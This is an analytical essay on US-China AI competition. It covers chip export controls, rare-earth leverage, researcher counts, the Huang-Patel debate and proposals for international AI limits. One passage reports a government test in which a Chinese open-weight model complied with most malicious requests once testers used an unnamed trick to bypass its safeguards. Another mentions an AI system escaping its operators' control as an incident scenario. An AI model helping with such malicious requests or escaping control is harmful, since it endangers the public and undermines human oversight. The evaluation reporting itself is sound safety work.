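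China is trying to replace the foreign machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its own first prototype in 2001, and it took about 18 years for chips made with the technology to go on sale. China should be faster because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's designs, but a working chip is still a long way from reliable mass production.

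### Scientific conferences

Attempts to exclude Chinese researchers from scientific exchange have been brief. In May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of IEEE's branches in protest. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department confirmed that peer review did not break the rules.

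Something similar happened at NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference's instructions that year said it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a government search tool that covers many lists, including the trade blacklist. The rule would have excluded Huawei and several Chinese universities with military ties. Chinese scientific organisations called for a boycott, and one said it would stop paying for researchers to attend. The organisers then apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and limited the ban to a much narrower list, mainly of terrorists and criminals.

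The law did not require the broader ban in either case, which made it easy to withdraw. The organisers of NeurIPS also had a practical reason to withdraw theirs. About 40% of the authors at the previous conference worked in China, and losing even half of them would have made the conference a much less useful place to learn about AI.

### Rare earths

China has its own export controls, and they have been most effective on rare earths. These 17 metals are used in, among other things, the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chip-making machines. They are not especially rare, but separating them is difficult and polluting. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes an even larger share of the magnets. Other countries could more easily go a few months without most other Chinese products.

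| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making machines | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Sharply raises tariffs | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Adds five more rare earths and many foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
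| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October measures for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to AI chips | Threatens countermeasures |

The licences of April 2025 left Ford short of magnets within weeks, and it closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. That month Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July as part of an agreement in which Beijing approved more rare-earth exports.

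In October 2025 China copied a method from the American chip controls, which can require an American licence for a foreign product if its makers used American technology. Beijing said that foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, with special scrutiny for uses in advanced chips. Within a month the two governments had agreed on a truce, and the United States had suspended a rule that would have put thousands more Chinese companies under its export controls. This is the clearest case of China using its share of an industry to win a concession on technology.

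Mainstream chips can give Beijing similar leverage. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of the company's chips, and Honda soon had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China needed to control only one stage in the production of a part that carmakers could not quickly replace, not 60% of the world's mainstream chips.

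In both cases China's leverage came from a narrow bottleneck, so its share of the whole technology industry is a poor measure of that leverage. Using the leverage may also weaken it, by prompting other countries to develop their own suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Like Beijing's support for Huawei, this effort to build up a domestic supplier will take years.

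BIS issued the American rule on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, despite the threat of new rare-earth controls. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persisted. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that AI chips did not appear in China's official account of the meeting, and Trump suggested in an interview that week that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027.

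## Do these shares show that China cannot be excluded from frontier AI?

These shares do not show that China cannot be excluded from frontier AI. China has so many researchers that the United States probably could not keep it from ever building advanced models, but a shortage of chips can still delay those models and limit how many copies China runs. China's share of the technology industry matters even less, because both the cost of excluding China and its power to resist come from a few narrow parts of that industry.

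### From researchers to models

Huang reasons that a country with so many AI researchers will build frontier AI whatever the US government does. This follows only if China has or can get everything else its researchers need.

The argument hardly depends on whether China has 50%, 41% or 10% of the world's top researchers. DeepSeek credited 356 people on seven papers. If the Carnegie Endowment's sample is representative, about 10,400 NeurIPS 2025 authors work in China, enough for 29 teams of that size. The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek's list includes data labellers and others who may never publish at NeurIPS. But a country with a fifth of China's researchers could still staff several such teams.

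Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls. It accepts that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that none of these helps without enough compute, and that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by getting around the controls and distilling American models. If so, closing those routes would widen the gap, while Huang's view implies that it would change little. Nobody knows who is right, because Chinese laboratories have never had to manage without American chips. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may provide some evidence. According to National Law Review, it can apply even to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

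What the two shares imply also depends on what China is denied.

| What others deny China | What its many researchers imply | What its large industry implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | China would use extra chips well, but may not be able to make them | Little, because China is weak in AI chips, fast memory and the most advanced chip-making machines |
| People and knowledge | Exclusion mostly fails, because 97% of top researchers in China also studied there | Returning researchers can find good jobs |
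| Markets | Chinese laboratories can publish good open-weight models, which foreigners can download | Foreign sellers lose revenue |
| A part in making rules | Limits that leave China out do not cover a large part of the field | China can demand concessions where it controls a bottleneck |

The argument from researchers is strongest against restrictions on people and weakest against restrictions on chips, which is where Huang uses it.

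### Too costly or too strong?

A large technology industry could protect China from exclusion in two ways. Shutting China out might do the United States more harm than good, or China might be able to supply itself and retaliate.

The cost depends on whether American companies can sell elsewhere what they don't sell in China. Huang told Patel that demand for AI chips currently exceeds supply. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips that China would have bought, so it loses much less than the $50 billion a year that Huang says the Chinese market is worth. Sales to China could also leave fewer chips for American laboratories. But Nvidia struggled to resell chips it had designed for China, and partly as a result it took a charge of several billion dollars in 2025. Huang also expects every shortage to end within two or three years. Nvidia would then lose more by not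 selling to China, because it could no longer count on other customers to buy those chips.

Even then, someone has to weigh the lost sales against a security benefit that has no market price. Huang wanted Patel to admit that every additional sale helps the American technology industry, and Patel wanted Huang to admit that every additional chip helps China train and run better models. Both claims are largely true. Huang nearly conceded Patel's claim when he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" They mainly disagreed about how much a short lead is worth.

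China's strength varies so much between industries that its overall share is a poor guide. Huawei's expected output of AI chips in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, so China cannot soon supply itself with them. It can retaliate, mainly because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. A country with 5% of the world's technology industry and the same share of rare-earth refining could do much the same damage.

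### Would developers move to Huawei?

In his main argument about losses, Huang is concerned with the future more than with present sales. Programmers want their software to run on as many computers as possible, so they write first for the most common chips. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and programmers write for them using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Each new program makes the chips more useful to the next buyer. Huang compares this with x86 and ARM, the processor designs used in most personal computers and phones, which rivals have found very hard to displace.

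He fears the same process will start around Huawei once customers in India, Africa or the Middle East download Chinese models that run best on Huawei's chips.

Patel replied that the leading developers are not tied to one chip maker. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and Google's chips arguably trained two of the three best models at the time. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large companies, which can afford to write their own low-level software. Patel added that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China, but Chinese rivals still overtook them. Huang answered that people can change car brands easily but computing systems are much harder to replace. He said that Anthropic had to do a lot of work to use several kinds of chip, and that customers elsewhere will use whatever works immediately.

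They seem to be right about different customers. Suppose it costs $50 million to move a laboratory's software to another chip. A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on compute would recover this in a year if the new chip cut that spending by 1%, but a startup that spends $1 million a year would never recover it. Frontier developers are therefore the least tied to Nvidia, and Huang's argument works better as a warning about future sales to ordinary businesses.

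Huawei would also need chips to export. Half of its expected 2026 output would be less than 2% of what Nvidia makes, and Chinese customers are already short of chips. Patel doubted that foreign buyers would choose 7nm chips when Nvidia was selling much more advanced ones. Huang said that transistors matter less than people think, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times better than its older Hopper chips and better transistors account for only a 75% improvement. By those figures, other improvements contributed a factor of almost 29 (50 ÷ 1.75), but Huang had introduced the 50 as a gain in energy efficiency, so it does not measure speed. Nvidia made those other improvements, and Huawei would have to match them with worse transistors.

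If it is hard to get developers to switch chips, selling chips to China now may not win many of them back, because companies that have adapted their software to Huawei's chips would have to pay to switch again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips and software, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

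### Does withholding chips help China make its own?

Huang and Milton Mueller say the controls have sped up China's chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips, and that the gap in computing power appears to be widening anyway.

The reply is incomplete, because China can progress faster than it would have without controls and still fall further behind. The additional Chinese chips would have to make up for the missing American ones, and so far they don't come close. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put in Southeast Asia would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire expected output in 2026. Refusing those two companies would therefore deprive China of more compute than Huawei is expected to add this year, even on the clearly false assumption that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls.

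The balance could change in the 2030s, when a larger Huawei might supply China well and export its surplus. The controls may therefore give the United States a bigger lead now but a stronger competitor later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter.

Denying China chipmaking machines, by contrast, makes it harder for Chinese suppliers to meet the demand that chip controls shift to them. Smith says hardly anyone disputes these equipment controls, and that people are still debating sales of finished chips only because the equipment controls have worked. If China could make large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's, refusing to sell it Nvidia's would achieve little. ChinaTalk thinks Washington has neglected this side of the policy. It describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would apply equipment controls to all of China instead of to listed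 companies, stop foreign engineers from servicing machines already there, and press allies to adopt the same rules by a deadline. The bill could provoke Beijing into restricting rare earths again, but ChinaTalk argues that Beijing would have less reason to retaliate against a law, because the president could say he had no power to change it.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of controls can argue for a head start without claiming that China will never catch up. Patel's argument for one depends on how much others can do with the extra time. Anthropic says that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their usual monthly number. At that rate, a one-month lead gives defenders time for more than a year and a half of ordinary repairs.

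Firefox is probably a favourable example, because its makers have skilled security staff and can send updates to users quickly. A hospital or water company may run old software for years after a fix is available. Anthropic also chose the example, and a count of bugs doesn't show how dangerous they were.

Smith adds a military reason. He thinks an American lead in AI could help to offset China's advantage in producing physical weapons such as drones. He calls this argument coherent but says it depends on many assumptions. ChinaTalk, which also favours controls, is cautious about how much a lead in hacking can achieve. Opponents adapt by cutting important systems off from the internet or using private networks, so a software advantage tends to fade quickly, and wars still require large numbers of weapons.

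A country has to keep renewing an advantage that fades quickly. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In May 2026, it estimated the lead to be at least several months. It argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that he still worried about a race, and that this was compatible with export controls because he meant a race between equals.

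A bigger lead over China makes it possible for American laboratories to slow down, but they may not, because they also compete with one another. Even a 12-month lead does nothing to reduce that pressure. Controls could also make China try harder. Huang told Patel that treating China as an enemy is unlikely to make the world safer.

Huang also objected that if the United States should withhold whatever helps China run powerful models, the same reasoning would cover ordinary processors, memory and even electricity. Supporters of controls therefore need a reason to single out AI chips. Chhabra (2025) gave one in testimony to the Senate for Anthropic, calling access to AI chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that the United States can control. The United States can't control China's access to electricity in the same way, because China has plenty of its own. Washington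 Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) similarly quotes Amodei as saying that chips are the ingredient in which America has its greatest advantage.

Huang also complained that the controls sacrifice chip companies for the benefit of companies that make models. Nvidia and Anthropic are both asking for policies that would help them, though Anthropic gives up some business by following its own advice. It bars companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, and Washington Technology reports that this policy costs it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That loss is small beside the $50 billion market Huang wants for Nvidia, and controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

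### Good researchers make chips more valuable

China's researchers make the country hard to stop, but they also increase what it would gain from each additional chip. The earlier model of research output gives researchers and compute equal weight. If China has 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States and a seventh of the compute, its research output in that model is about 41% of the US level.

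If China's compute doubled, its output would rise by 17 percentage points, to about 59% of the American level. The same chips would raise American output by only 7% if they went to the United States instead. If China had half as many researchers, it would gain 12 points from the chips instead of 17. The size of China's research workforce is therefore a reason to expect chip controls to have more effect, as Patel argued. It also gives Chinese companies a reason to pay well for Nvidia's chips, which makes the market attractive to Nvidia.

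In the model, an additional researcher adds almost three times as much to research in the United States as in China, because the United States has more compute per researcher. So when the United States denies a visa to a researcher who would have stayed, it loses more research than China gains. The model leaves out secrets that researchers might take home, and its equal weights are only an assumption. But if the aim is to keep a lead, withholding chips and admitting most researchers makes more sense than doing the reverse.

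### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do research, a country can add researchers by running more copies of a model. It would then use compute to do some of the research as well as to run experiments, and having more human researchers would matter less.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could change the balance. Let *m* be the amount of research work that AI does in the United States, as a multiple of what human researchers do there. Assume that both countries have equally good models, use the same share of their compute for this work, and can freely replace people with AI. With *R* as China's relative number of researchers and *C* as its relative compute, China's research labour relative to America's is

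(*R* + *m* × *C*) / (1 + *m*)

The table uses a seventh for *C*. Its two columns use the count of NeurIPS authors and Digital Science's broader count of active researchers.

| Work done by AI, compared with people in the US | China's labour with 1.2 times as many researchers | China's labour with 3.6 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| A quarter as much | 0.99 | 2.91 |
| As much | 0.67 | 1.87 |
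| Four times as much | 0.35 | 0.83 |

China's lead among top researchers disappears once AI in the United States does about 23% as much work as people there, and its lead in the broader count disappears once AI does about three times as much work as people. These figures cover only labour, and the United States would also have more compute for experiments.

Some evidence suggests that the change has begun. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic expects frontier models to do more of the work of building their successors, turning a lead in compute into a lead in algorithms and then a lasting lead in AI. But claims about how much work AI does inside these companies depend on what the companies measure and choose to publish. Anthropic also sells AI for writing code, and it uses its prediction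 about successors to argue for export controls.

AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the research. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster, the researcher gets about 47% more done. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 67%, because the researcher would still have to choose problems, wait for experiments and judge the results. Chinese researchers can use AI to write code too, and this probably takes much less compute than running experiments. So far, automation may therefore have helped both countries by similar proportions.

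If AI agents began to plan and run large numbers of experiments themselves, that would favour the United States much more. People might still be the bottleneck for a while if they had to check the results. A few excellent researchers directing many agents could become extremely valuable, while thousands of average researchers became less valuable. Huang's count of researchers would then be a worse measure of strength than it is now, although China also has many excellent researchers.

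### Limits without China

Export controls restrict what China can build, but they don't make American models safer. Amodei writes that export controls and transparency rules are "not enough", and now wants binding regulation in the United States. Independent experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to aircraft certification.

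Strict American rules would not keep unsafe open-weight Chinese models out of the country the way a country can keep out unsafe foreign aircraft, because anyone, including criminals, can download these models and remove whatever safeguards they have. Anthropic cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

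National rules could still control the most capable models while American laboratories remain ahead. If the lead is six months, the United States can delay a dangerous model for up to six months before a Chinese laboratory is likely to have something similar. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow longer tests. This extra time, though limited, is the best safety argument for export controls.

Amodei has also proposed a coalition of democracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as an alliance whose members share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten chip controls. Such a coalition would have real power over hardware, because the leading makers of advanced chips, fast memory and chip-making machines are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It could slow Chinese training, but it could not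 control how Chinese laboratories use the chips they already have.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that democracies weaken their claim to make the rules when they exclude others from writing them. If frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, the institute argues, its governance must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes that the United Nations General Assembly begin work on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. That effort would include China, but the United States would probably resist it. President Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

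A coalition can be compatible with an agreement with China. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects those talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Such a lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, or more suspicious that any limit was meant to keep China behind.

### Limits with China

A binding international limit on frontier AI would have to include China to last. A treaty without China would leave out two-fifths of top-tier researchers and the laboratories closest behind the American ones.

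Under one proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the amount of computation in a training run. Because neither government trusts the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Tracking chips is easier than monitoring ideas, but still difficult. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the AI compute that China had bought or made legally by then. Foreign inspectors would find chips made in China even harder to trace, which is a drawback of pushing China towards its own suppliers.

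China's researchers matter more to such a treaty than to Huang's argument about chips. As they and others find better algorithms, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap would gradually stop working. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict some kinds of research as well. Research limits would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply but can't readily tell what thousands of researchers are working on.

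The two governments have actually agreed to far less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement, as quoted, limits what anyone may build.

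Bessent described more practical aims before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November. The two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct way to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps are useful and require little trust, because a government can warn a rival about an AI system that has escaped its operators' control without revealing how to build one.

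After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader and vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

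The talks continued even though Washington had tightened its controls on rented chips three days before the leaders met. Bessent said that keeping people involved in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. So far, exclusion from chips has not prevented China from joining talks about rules. The United States did not need a lead of 12 to 24 months to start the talks, though it might need one to get more than general promises.

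Huang's proposal for an agreement on what AI should not be used for has thus partly become American policy. ChinaTalk called his faith in such dialogue naive because a truce on hacking that President Obama sought from Xi lasted, by its account, perhaps three months. The new military understanding could fail in a similar way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision, but a foreign government would struggle to find out whether the officer had assessed the target or simply approved it.
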